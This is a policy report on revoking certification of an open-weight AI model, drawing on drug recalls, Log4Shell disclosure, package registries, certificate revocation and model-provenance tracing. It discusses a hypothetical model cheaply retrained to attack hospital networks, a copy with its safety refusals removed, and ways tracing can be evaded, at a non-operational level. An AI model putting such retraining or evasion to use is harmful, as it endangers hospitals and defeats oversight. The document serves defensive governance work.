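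### Why withdrawals work although pills stay in homes

When the FDA revoked Makena's approval, it made further distribution unlawful, but it acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation and told patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider. The FDA could leave these supplies in circulation because patients depend on other people to continue treatment with a prescription drug.

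A full course of Makena was a weekly injection for about 21 weeks. A woman halfway through when the FDA withdrew approval would have needed a doctor willing to prescribe more and a pharmacist able to supply it. Doctors also take advice from their professional bodies. Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which had backed Makena, planned to update its guidance within days. Insurers also generally don't pay for drugs that have lost approval.

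Pharmacists also keep records of who received what. For the most serious recalls, an FDA (1980) policy requires them to notify the doctors of affected patients, and the doctors decide whether to contact the patients. If a pharmacist can't tell who received the faulty batch, the pharmacist must notify the doctors of everyone who received the drug. If nobody can identify the patients, the FDA must warn the general public.

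For an open-weight model, that last resort would often be the first step, because there is no equivalent of pharmacy records to show who has the file. Public warnings can also do harm. Some health insurers now send patients letters about recalls that extend only to pharmacies or wholesalers, and the FDA worries that confused patients may stop taking medicines they need. A hospital that hurriedly switched off an AI system over a minor fault could similarly harm patients.

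### Supplies that never run out

Withdrawing a drug also works because people use it up. A patient who has 30 tablets at home and takes one a day will run out in a month. Some people will forget a packet in a drawer, but it will eventually expire. Making more of the drug would take ingredients, equipment and skill.

People who have a copy of Heron can use it every day for years, and it won't run out. Any of them can also make another copy in minutes for almost nothing, so there may be more copies a year after the revocation than on the day it happened.

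The comparison with drugs is more useful for organisations that rely on others to keep a model running. If the software company that maintains a hospital's Heron-based system refused to continue after the revocation, the hospital would be much like a patient whose doctor won't renew a prescription.

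## Software vulnerability notices and revoked digital certificates

Old software, like a model's weights, doesn't expire, and software makers have decades of practice warning people about files they can't recall. Certifiers of AI models could learn from how software makers announce security flaws and how web browsers stop trusting a website's certificate.

### How a software flaw becomes public

Log4j is a free component that records what a program does, such as each attempt to log in. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it, and thousands of other programs contain it. In late 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported that Log4j treated some of the text it recorded as instructions. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker only had to get Log4j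 to record a certain line of text, for example by sending it to a website as the name of their browser. The website's server might then download and run the attacker's code.

The flaw became known as Log4Shell. It went through the usual steps of what the industry calls coordinated disclosure, though not smoothly:

1. Private report. Chen told Apache first, so that the volunteers could write a fix before attackers learned of the flaw.
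2. Embargo. People who know about a flaw keep it secret until an agreed date, often up to 90 days away. This secret lasted about two weeks before someone posted a working attack online.
3. Identifier. The public CVE register lists the flaw as CVE-2021-44228, so everyone can be sure they mean the same one.
4. Advisory. Apache published the affected versions, the severity and instructions for users.
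5. Patch. Apache released a repaired version, then several more because the first repair was incomplete.
6. Uptake. Users had to install the patch.

Publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as users. According to *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attackers exploit fewer than 4% of known flaws, but they begin exploiting 42% of those on the day of disclosure. Disclosure is still worthwhile because the same notice tells users how to protect themselves.

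### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

The 2021 directive also set up a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of an attack, and users have a clear remedy, such as an update. Federal civilian agencies normally had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. An agency that couldn't fix the software in time had to remove it from its network, and CISA gave no waivers. Like the FAA's orders to airlines, this rule applied to the product's users, regardless of what its maker did.

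CISA (2026) updated these rules on 10 June with a new directive, BOD 26-04. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that now determine how long an agency has to fix a flaw: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total control. If every answer is yes, the agency has three days and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Less urgent flaws get longer deadlines, and some can wait until the next major upgrade.

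Agencies must adopt these deadlines by 7 December 2026. A law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch.

CISA handles one group of unpatchable products separately. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that a February 2026 directive makes agencies phase out equipment at the edge of their networks, such as old routers, once its maker stops supplying security updates. The deadlines run over two years. A revoked open-weight model would be much like those routers, since it may never be repaired, and a government could likewise set a deadline for its agencies to stop using it.

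The catalogue also shows why an authority needs a way to correct its mistakes. CISA said in its published answers about the 2021 directive that it would delete an entry only if the maker's update did more harm than the flaw. But CISA (2023) deleted an entry for a D-Link router because there wasn't enough evidence to keep it. A developer whose model's certificate was wrongly revoked could lose customers within days, so any correction would have to reach everyone who received the original notice.

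### How long Log4j persisted

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Many companies couldn't quickly find their copies of Log4j because it was inside other products they had bought.

Estimates of how quickly people updated depend on what researchers counted. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found that about 73% of software packages using Log4j moved to a safe version within three months, and 95% within a year. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) found slower updating among libraries in Maven, a public store of Java components. The share of libraries still affected took 308 days to fall by half, partly because many libraries got Log4j through another component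 and their owners had to wait for someone else to update it. After 15 months, Log4Shell still affected 392 of the 9,220 projects the researchers checked.

People also kept downloading the vulnerable versions. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 13% of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 still contained the flaw, almost four years after safe versions came out. Sonatype runs the main Maven repository, so it can count downloads directly, but it also sells tools for finding such flaws. Automated systems often download the same file many times, so the roughly 40 million vulnerable downloads are not a count of users. Singh and colleagues were still recording Log4Shell attacks in October 2025, so attackers evidently thought vulnerable systems were still worth looking for.

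One study is even less encouraging about people who run AI models themselves, many of whom use Ollama, a free program that runs downloaded models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the internet daily for a year and found publicly reachable Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses. They also tracked five known flaws in Ollama itself. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running an outdated version had upgraded by the end of the study. The overall figures for some flaws improved much more, but mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software.

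People who leave a server open to the internet are probably more careless than most, and some of the servers that disappeared may have moved to a new address or gone behind a firewall. But these owners ignored a free update that would have protected their own machines, much as many drivers ignored the free Takata repair. Xu and colleagues see more promise in having cloud companies warn their customers, since ten providers accounted for nearly half of the servers in the study.

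### How package registries withdraw a release

Programmers usually get components like Log4j through tools that download them from a package registry, such as PyPI for the Python language or crates.io for Rust. Registries are the closest equivalent in ordinary software to the platforms that host AI models, and they have several ways to withdraw a bad release.

| Action | New users | People who already have it |
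|---|---|---|
| Yanking a release (crates.io) | Tools skip it, but the file can still be downloaded directly | Copies keep working, and projects that recorded the exact version can still fetch it |
| Quarantining a project (PyPI) | Tools can't install it, but an administrator can restore it | Copies keep working |
| Removing a project (PyPI) | It is gone, almost irreversibly | Copies keep working |

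PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that administrators' main tool against malicious software used to be deleting the whole project. They had to be sure before deleting one, and the registry had only one full-time security employee. Quarantine lets them act quickly and investigate afterwards. In the first few months they quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, whose owner had fixed the problem.

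A model-hosting platform could do the same when an issuer suspends a certificate. If a test later turned out to be faulty, the platform could restore the model without the developer uploading it again. PyPI also publishes each project's status in machine-readable form, so installation tools and sites that copy its contents can pass on a warning.

Package owners often don't explain why they yank a release, however. Li, Cogo and Bezemer (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry*, found that 46% of Rust packages had relied on at least one yanked release, but owners gave a reason for only 5.3% of the packages with yanked releases. Some owners had yanked a release because of a dangerous bug, and others because they had given it the wrong version number. Without a stated reason, a user can't tell whether to switch immediately or ignore the warning.

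### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's Cyber Resilience Act made it a legal duty, from 11 September 2026, for companies to tell a government about flaws in their products, which had been largely voluntary. The Act covers makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, and it applies to products already on the market.

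*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the deadlines. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The maker files each report once, on a shared platform, and a national response team passes it to other countries where the product is on sale.

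The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, organisations such as Apache that support free software for commercial use without selling it as a product. Stewards don't have to report until 11 December 2027, and then only so far as they are involved in a product's development. They are also exempt from administrative fines. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* warns that this exemption must be checked in the text as corrected in July 2025, because the original wording misstates it. Fines for everyone else also appear to start only in December 2027.

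Probably none of this would apply to the $200 attack on Heron. A program built around Heron would be a software product, but a bare file of weights might not be. A bigger obstacle is that the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that an attacker has used in a system without the owner's permission, and someone who retrains Heron on their own computer is the owner. If they then break into a hospital's computer systems, the flaw they exploit is in the hospital's software, so the maker of that software, not Heron's developer, would have to file a report.

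Reporting flaws to governments also carries risks. The US Cyber Safety Review Board worried that China's disclosure rules could give the Chinese government early knowledge of flaws that it could exploit. The EU's system lets a national team delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances. A government database of ways to make AI models dangerous would be a tempting target for thieves and spies, and its contents would stay useful for longer than information about software flaws, because nobody could patch the models.

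### How browsers reject a website's certificate

A website's certificate is a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular web address. When you visit your bank's website, your browser checks the certificate to make sure you have reached the real bank. This kind of certificate has little in common with a safety certificate for an AI model.

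A certificate authority can't retrieve a certificate after issuing it. If a thief steals a bank's secret key, the thief can keep presenting the bank's certificate and pose as the bank. The authority therefore adds the certificate's serial number to a public list of revoked certificates and relies on browsers to check the list.

For years, browsers did a poor job of checking whether certificates had been revoked. A browser would download a list of revoked certificates or ask the authority about a single one, but most browsers connected anyway if no answer came. Otherwise, a fault at one authority could have cut people off from thousands of websites. But an attacker who controls the connection can block the answer. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps when you crash.

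Chrome and Firefox now fetch compact lists of revoked certificates in advance. The industry is also shortening the maximum life of certificates, which fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029. Earlier expiry limits the harm when a browser misses a revocation.

Browser makers can also reject everything an authority has issued, as they did with the Dutch authority DigiNotar. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar's systems and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't tell the public.

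In late August, an Iranian Gmail user reported a strange warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the genuine keys for Google's sites. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that browsers at about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false certificate. Whoever was using it could have read those users' email.

DigiNotar had no reliable record of what the intruder had issued, so it couldn't revoke the false certificates one by one. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft instead sent out updates that rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including valid ones, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Many Dutch government websites depended on the certificates, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to switch.

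The browser makers succeeded because a few companies control the software that most people use to visit websites and can update it remotely. Computers that never got the update kept accepting DigiNotar's certificates. Plenty of software other than browsers doesn't check for revoked certificates unless someone sets it up to.

### Checking a model before running it

A file of weights does nothing until another program loads it, and that program could check whether the model has been revoked, as a browser does with a certificate. Ollama, for example, could compute a model's hash before loading it and look for that hash on a list of revoked models. Hospital technicians who had missed the notice about Heron would then see a warning the next time they started it.

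Having Ollama check models against a list of revoked ones would take little work and would help users who want to avoid those models. Anyone else could easily bypass the check. Ollama is open source, so a user can delete the check, and other programs run the same models. A modified copy of a revoked model also wouldn't match the list.

The last problem resembles DigiNotar's, where nobody could list all the bad certificates. DigiNotar's status service eventually began reporting certificates as valid only if it had a record of issuing them. A hospital could similarly allow its computers to load only files whose hashes are on a list of currently certified models. Modified copies would then fail the check automatically. The hospital would have to get any model it fine-tuned certified before using it, which seems reasonable for a system that drafts discharge letters but would be unreasonable on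 a student's laptop.

Some hospitals will want to keep their models off the internet to protect patients' data, so their computers couldn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. For these hospitals, the issuer could adopt the shorter certificate lifetimes used on the web. If each certificate lasted 90 days and a technician had to load a new one by hand, an isolated computer could keep using a revoked model for three months at most. But a delay at the issuer could shut down a working system, so the software should give plenty of warning and perhaps a short grace period.

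Even a perfect check of a model's certification would protect fewer people than a browser's check of a site's certificate. If a false banking site fools your browser, you lose money, so you have a reason to want the check. When somebody uses Heron to attack a clinic, the clinic never sees the model file, so it has nothing to check.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

An issuer can't send out a notice until someone tells it about a flaw, and many AI companies make flaws difficult to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies. Only 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned flaws in AI. Companies that build models were the most likely to mention AI flaws. Many companies that build applications on other people's models had generic policies that didn't mention AI security.

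*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. It calls on developers to accept reports about more than conventional security holes and to promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. It also calls for shared infrastructure that would pass each report to everyone it might affect.

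The shared infrastructure matters most for open weights, because a flaw in Heron concerns the software developer in Lyon, the contractor in Sacramento and anyone else who has built on it, whereas a flaw in a hosted model is mainly its provider's problem. Legal protection may matter a little less, because a model's developer can't close the account of a researcher who is testing a downloaded copy, though it could still threaten to sue under the model's licence.

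*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes one trial that tested an open-weight model. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety team judged the reports and paid people who showed that the institute needed to change OLMo's documentation. Correcting the documentation is a sensible goal for a model already in circulation, since a developer can do that even when it can't correct the weights. But the trial was a single event with a willing developer, and people who had already downloaded OLMo had no particular reason to read the documentation again.

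### A draft model advisory

A model advisory could borrow most of its fields from software advisories. The table shows what an issuer might enter for Heron.

| Field | Entry for Heron | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for this flaw | Everyone |
| Files | Version name and hash of each certified file | Everyone |
| Derivatives | Versions known to share the flaw, marked as an incomplete list | Everyone |
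| Status | Certificate revoked, with the date | Everyone |
| Ground | A new technique has disproved the claim in the certificate | Everyone |
| Danger | Modified versions can help people attack hospital networks | Everyone |
| Evidence | Who reproduced the result, and how confident the issuer is | Everyone |
| Method | Training data, settings and test results | Vetted testers and defenders |
| Action | Separate instructions for hosting platforms, inference providers, deployers and likely targets | Everyone |
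| Replacement | A safer model, if there is one, and what it does worse | Everyone |
| Review | How to appeal, and when the issuer will look at the evidence again | Everyone |

The issuer should publish the advisory in plain language and in a form that software can read, as PyPI does with its status markers. A field stating the reason for revocation would spare users the guesswork that yanked Rust packages cause. If the issuer revoked the certificate because a test was faulty, for instance, a deployer might reasonably wait for a retest.

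The instructions for deployers need particular care. An unpatched copy of Log4j endangers the company that runs it, but the researcher's discovery doesn't make a hospital's copy of Heron any more dangerous to the hospital. It still summarises patient notes as well as before, and it won't attack anyone unless somebody retrains it. Telling the hospital to switch it off that night would do nothing about the copies that criminals have. A better instruction would be to guard the file, stop sharing it and plan a replacement. If the researcher had instead found that Heron invents drug doses, the right instruction would be to stop using it immediately.

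### When the flaw is a capability

Security researchers accept the risks of publicizing a flaw because a patch usually comes with the notice. An attacker using Heron wouldn't install a patch. CISA's 2021 criteria for its catalogue require a clear remedy, so the agency could list a flaw in Heron only if it counted "stop using the model" as one, and attackers wouldn't follow that instruction either.

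The most useful repairs may be to the systems Heron can attack, rather than to Heron itself. If Heron is good at breaking into hospital networks because of particular weaknesses in their software, the makers of that software can fix them. Hospitals can then install the fixes and disconnect machines that don't need to be online. Heron's advisory would then be most important to hospitals that have never used Heron.

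From a public revocation, someone looking for a hacking tool would also learn which model to download and, if the notice mentioned the $200, that preparing it is cheap. The draft advisory therefore leaves the method and its cost out of the public version, but the news that a method exists will still encourage some people to look for it.

Silence would be worse in most cases. DigiNotar kept quiet for weeks, and people in Iran went on trusting a false certificate. Criminals may already know about Heron, in which case secrecy only keeps the news from hospitals. The issuer would also struggle to explain why a popular model had disappeared from its download page.

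A short embargo seems the best compromise. The issuer could confirm the result with a second laboratory, then privately warn the hosting platforms and the makers of hospital software. It could publish the advisory once the platforms had taken down the weights. These steps might take days. An embargo of 90 days would make little sense if nobody was building a patch and people were still downloading the model. If a hospital software company needed a month to write a fix, the issuer could publish the revocation at once and withhold the technical details until the fix was ready.

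A biological capability is harder to handle than a software flaw, because society can't develop and distribute a vaccine as quickly as a hospital can update its computers. The issuer might announce the revocation and say almost nothing about why. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the decision was right, and the developer might suspect that a competitor was behind it. The issuer would need to show its evidence in confidence to the developer and a few independent experts, and let those experts say publicly whether they agreed.

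## Tracing copies and modified versions of a withdrawn model

The draft advisory for Heron has one field for the certified files and another for derivatives, which are models made from Heron's weights. An issuer can identify the certified files exactly by their hashes, but filling in the derivatives field is much harder, and it isn't obvious which modified versions a revocation should cover.

### Identifying an exact file

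SHA-256, a common method of computing a file's hash, works roughly like this:

1. The program reads the file as a long row of ones and zeros and cuts it into blocks of 512.
2. It takes a fixed starting number, 256 binary digits long, and scrambles the first block into it to get a new number of the same length.
3. It scrambles the second block into that result, and carries on to the end of the file.
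4. It writes the final number as 64 letters and digits, which are the file's hash.

The file's name and source make no difference, and two different files practically never share a hash.

Each step in calculating a hash uses the result of the one before, so a change anywhere in the file affects every later step. Suppose someone changes one of Heron's billions of weights from 0.0213 to 0.0214. No user would notice, but about half the binary digits in the hash would change, and comparing the old and new hashes would not reveal that the two files are nearly identical.

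People also change files for innocent reasons. Saving the same weights in another format produces a new hash, as does compressing a model to fit on a laptop, which often means storing each weight less precisely. A different hash therefore doesn't prove that a file contains a different model, although a matching hash does prove that the file is a copy of the revoked one.

### Three models that came back

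Hashes are still useful, because many of the copies that appear after a withdrawal are exact ones.

Meta offered its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, but only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a download link appeared on the forum 4chan a week later. Users promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing software and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. CyberScoop reported that people could also get it through BitTorrent links.

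Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024, although company policy required a safety board to approve it first, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). They deleted it within hours, and Android Authority quotes their explanation that they had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model before the deletion and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

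At least one company, OctoAI, was also selling access to WizardLM-2 8x22B. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company had hosted the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep changing what it offered under that name. OctoAI was open about this, but a search of its model list for "WizardLM" would have found nothing.

The third model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, had been public for almost two years when the company Runway deleted the original repository. A user notice, muhammad-mujtaba-ai's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, dates the removal to August 2024. It is unclear how soon the first replacement appeared, but many people already had the files. In a later forum thread, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone who couldn't download the model was directed to another repository with the same content.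 Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* shows that the owner of another copy labels it a mirror of the deleted repository.

After the official page was deleted, people who wanted one of these models had to find a new address, but they didn't have to look very hard. A platform could find exact copies with a single search for the original's hash, as long as somebody had recorded the hash before the files disappeared. It could not find modified versions that way, and WizardLM-2 was itself a modified version of another company's model, Mixtral 8x22B.

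### Declared parents

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from in a "base_model" tag. If everyone filled in this tag correctly, an issuer could follow the tags from Heron to its derivatives, then to their derivatives, and so on.

A list of the modified versions of a popular model would be long. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on Alibaba's Qwen models in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the number built on Meta's models, while 82,506 were built on Google's. People added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year.

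Other counts differ widely because people define "derivative" differently. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put Qwen's total at over 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes models with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only repackaged to run on a personal computer. By that measure, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 and Meta's Llama for 11%. This definition suits a study of who is building new things, but an issuer would need to include the repackaged copies because they run the same model.

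These totals cover whole families. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so revoking one might affect a few hundred derivatives on average, and far more if the model is popular. Hugging Face found that its 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each. An issuer could therefore reach most ordinary users by checking the popular derivatives first.

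### How restrictions fade between generations

A notice about the original model also has to reach people who use its distant descendants. The best evidence on this comes from *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026; a different Xu from the one who studied Ollama servers). The paper examines restrictions on use, such as a licence term against making malware, rather than revocations, but in both cases people using a descendant need to learn a fact about a model it derives from.

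The team collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. Their software looked for each model's parents in its tags, description and name, and found 1,033,781 links. They checked the results for a sample of 417 models against GPT-5's answers. About 94% of the links the software found were right, and it found about 94% of the links it should have. It did worse on models with no declared parent, wrongly assigning one to nearly a third of them. An issuer relying on such software could send warnings about Heron to people who had never used it. The check also couldn't show whether uploaders had described their models truthfully.

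A second program searched the licences for restrictions on harmful uses and found them on 1,916 original models. Those models had 133,812 descendants within ten steps.

Xu and colleagues then measured how many descendants still showed a restriction. The share fell with a half-life of 1.31 steps, where a step might be one round of fine-tuning or compression. If *h* is the number of steps from the original, the share is roughly

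2^(−*h*/1.31),

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Weights pass from parent to child automatically, but a restriction survives only if each new uploader writes it down again.

They also asked how often the public record was enough to tell what restrictions applied to a model. It was enough for only 38% of direct derivatives. The share went back above half at some points over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The "governance horizon" in the paper's title is the first step at which the share is 20% or less, which they put at seven.

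The situation is worse than that number suggests. With a cut-off of 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be a single step. Most derivatives are only a few steps from an original, so an issuer should worry more about the 38%.

Software packages on PyPI fared better. Xu and colleagues scored how strict their licences were, starting from 1.00 for the strictest. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. They think this is because packages list their components in a form that other programs can read. The comparison is only suggestive, since they measured how strict the licences were for packages, but whether restrictions were present in the other case.

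They also simulated three rules that a platform could apply to models with missing licence information. Two rules copied the terms from a model's ancestors. These had no effect on the horizon when the platform applied them to half of the models or fewer, and worked reliably only when it applied them to nearly all. Many models had no ancestor with clear terms to copy. The third rule also gave those models a default restriction. When the platform applied it to 75% of the models with missing information, the horizon moved to about 20 steps on average, although individual runs ranged from 8 to more than 30.

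A revocation notice could reach more descendants than these restrictions did. Xu and colleagues found the 133,812 descendants because the links to their parents had survived, even where the restrictions had disappeared. A platform could follow the same kind of links from Heron and attach a notice to every declared descendant, without relying on the developers of intermediate models to repeat it. The platform would miss models whose makers had not named a parent, and models on other sites. Toh and Jain point out that attribution gets weaker each time somebody modifies a model and uploads it again.

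### Recognising a derivative that nobody declared

When a model has no declared parent, investigators can look for signs of one in the model itself.

The most direct way to trace copies and modified versions is to compare weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay far closer to its parent's than those of a model trained separately. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who reconstructed family trees from weights alone, and statistical tests that can determine with little computation whether two models were trained independently. But checking every public model on Hugging Face against Heron would take over two million comparisons, with perhaps thousands more each day for new uploads. An issuer could reduce the work by starting with models of the same size and design.

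Comparing weights works less well after heavy modification. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in weight similarity for some extensively fine-tuned models. After one common kind of compression, the weights couldn't be compared directly because they are stored differently. The paper's own method, based on how a model carries out its calculations, gave every fine-tuned model a similarity to its parent close to 1.

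Researchers can also look for a fingerprint, a trait that a model has naturally and that its derivatives tend to inherit. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern that appears when a model refuses a request. The method identified the parents of 76 derivatives with high accuracy, and the pattern survived compression, fine-tuning and merging. But the method was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, which is a serious weakness for tracing Heron because the version on BitTorrent has had its refusals removed.

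A watermark is a mark that the developer adds on purpose, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested such marks, which survived compression and, in most of the models, fine-tuning on two public datasets. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about watermarks in general. They cite evaluations in which common modifications made watermarks undetectable, and note that there are no standard tests for several modifications in a row. A developer must also add the watermark before release. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular model families and found no mention of any method of tracing copies.

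Published accuracy figures probably overstate how well these tools work. To measure accuracy, researchers need derivatives whose parents they already know, and the easiest to find are those whose makers declared the parent and so weren't trying to hide it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats Hugging Face's tags as the most reliable evidence of a model's origin.

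Tracing also risks accusing the wrong people. *Stemma* (2026) tests for this by including Qwen models that have similar designs and training recipes but separate origins, so a tool that confuses resemblance with descent would do badly. Even a small error rate matters when there are so many models. Suppose Heron has 500 undeclared derivatives among two million public models, and a test catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would find 475 real derivatives and wrongly flag about 20,000 other models. The issuer should therefore ask for training records or run a second kind of test before naming a matched model in a notice.

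All these methods need access to a model's weights or its answers, so none of them can find private copies.

### Which derivatives a revocation should cover

Even if an issuer could find every derivative of Heron, it would have to decide which ones to include.

The narrowest rule covers only files whose hashes appear in the notice. It is easy to apply and produces no false accusations. But a hospital that had compressed Heron to fit its own computers would get no warning, although it was running practically the same model. Anyone could escape the revocation by changing one weight.

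The broadest rule covers everything that Heron has influenced, including models trained on its outputs. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. A company might also have trained on some of Heron's answers without knowing it, because people post them on public websites. Nobody could apply the rule consistently, since *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. The rule would also cover many harmless models, such as one that learned from Heron how to sort customer emails.

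Another option is to set a threshold for extra training. A US export rule, since rescinded, used such a threshold for a different purpose. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule exempted models built on published weights if the additional training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the original training, whichever was higher. That covered virtually all derivatives. An issuer could instead treat every model below such a threshold as still being Heron. But the amount of extra training doesn't show whether the flaw is still there, and an inspector can't determine that amount from the model file.

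A workable rule would combine descent with a test for the flaw:

- The issuer states the flaw that led to the revocation and provides a test for it, which it can restrict to vetted testers if publishing it would be dangerous.
- It presumes that any model containing Heron's weights, even in altered form, has the same flaw. An identical hash or a declared parent is enough to trigger this presumption, but a fingerprint match is not enough by itself.
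- The maker of a derivative can escape by passing the test, as under the rule for generic drugs.
- A model trained only on Heron's outputs is not covered unless the issuer tests that model and finds the flaw.

If the issuer revoked the certificate over a clerical error, no derivative would be covered.

| Version | Exact files only | Everything influenced | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | Covered | Covered | Covered |
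| Compressed or fine-tuned copy | Not covered | Covered | Covered unless it passes the test |
| Merge of Heron with another model | Not covered | Covered | Covered unless it passes the test |
| Model trained only on Heron's outputs | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if the issuer finds the flaw |

Casper and colleagues say that researchers still lack good ways to measure how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Exempting models that contain only a little of Heron may seem fairer, but a minimum share would be hard to apply without such a measure. Testing the merged model for the flaw doesn't require knowing Heron's share.

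Distillation can make it hard to separate models that inherit another model's weights from those that learn from its outputs. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral made its three Ministral 3 models from a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1, by repeatedly removing parts and training what remained to imitate the original. The Ministral models inherited weights, so the presumption would apply to them if an issuer revoked the larger model's certificate. DeepSeek made one of its small models by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its much larger R1. The presumption would cover that small model if the Qwen model lost its certificate, but not automatically if R1 did, even though its reasoning skills came from R1. An issuer that revoked R1's certificate over a dangerous ability should therefore test the best-known models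 distilled from it straight away.

The rule also leaves testing to people who may have lost interest in their models. Hugging Face reports that activity around an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and someone who uploaded a fine-tuned Heron as a weekend project is unlikely to come back and test it, so some harmless models would carry a warning indefinitely. That seems acceptable if the presumption leads only to a warning and the suspension of any certificate the derivative holds. It would be much harder to defend if platforms deleted every untested derivative. The issuer could limit the unfairness by testing the most downloaded derivatives itself.

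## Duties that can bind hosts, cloud providers and deployers

Once an issuer has listed Heron's files and the derivatives that share its flaw, somebody has to act on the list. Anonymous BitTorrent users won't, but many people get their AI through a company or an employer, which is easier to find. The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* proposes that each rule for AI should target whoever controls a particular decision. After a revocation, hosting platforms still decide whether to offer the file, and deployers such as hospitals whether to run it.

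| Party | Duty | Legal basis | How to detect a breach | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Take down the files and warn users | Almost none yet; US supply-chain powers might supply one | Search for hashes and declared derivatives | Mirrors, foreign sites, BitTorrent |
| Inference provider | Stop serving the model | The same powers, or a new statute | Open an account and test the service | Rename the model or serve it from abroad |
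| Cloud company | Check customers and act on notices | US chip export rules, for some foreign-owned customers | Audit customer records | False identities, foreign clouds |
| Regulated deployer | Stop using the model or justify keeping it | Sector rules, and the EU's for high-risk systems | Inspections and software inventories | Undeclared use by staff or suppliers |
| Public buyer | Exclude the model | Purchasing rules and device bans | Supplier declarations, device scans | A derivative hidden inside another product |
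| Insurer | Refuse cover for the model | The insurance contract | Questions before cover, investigation after a claim | Go without insurance |

### Hosting platforms

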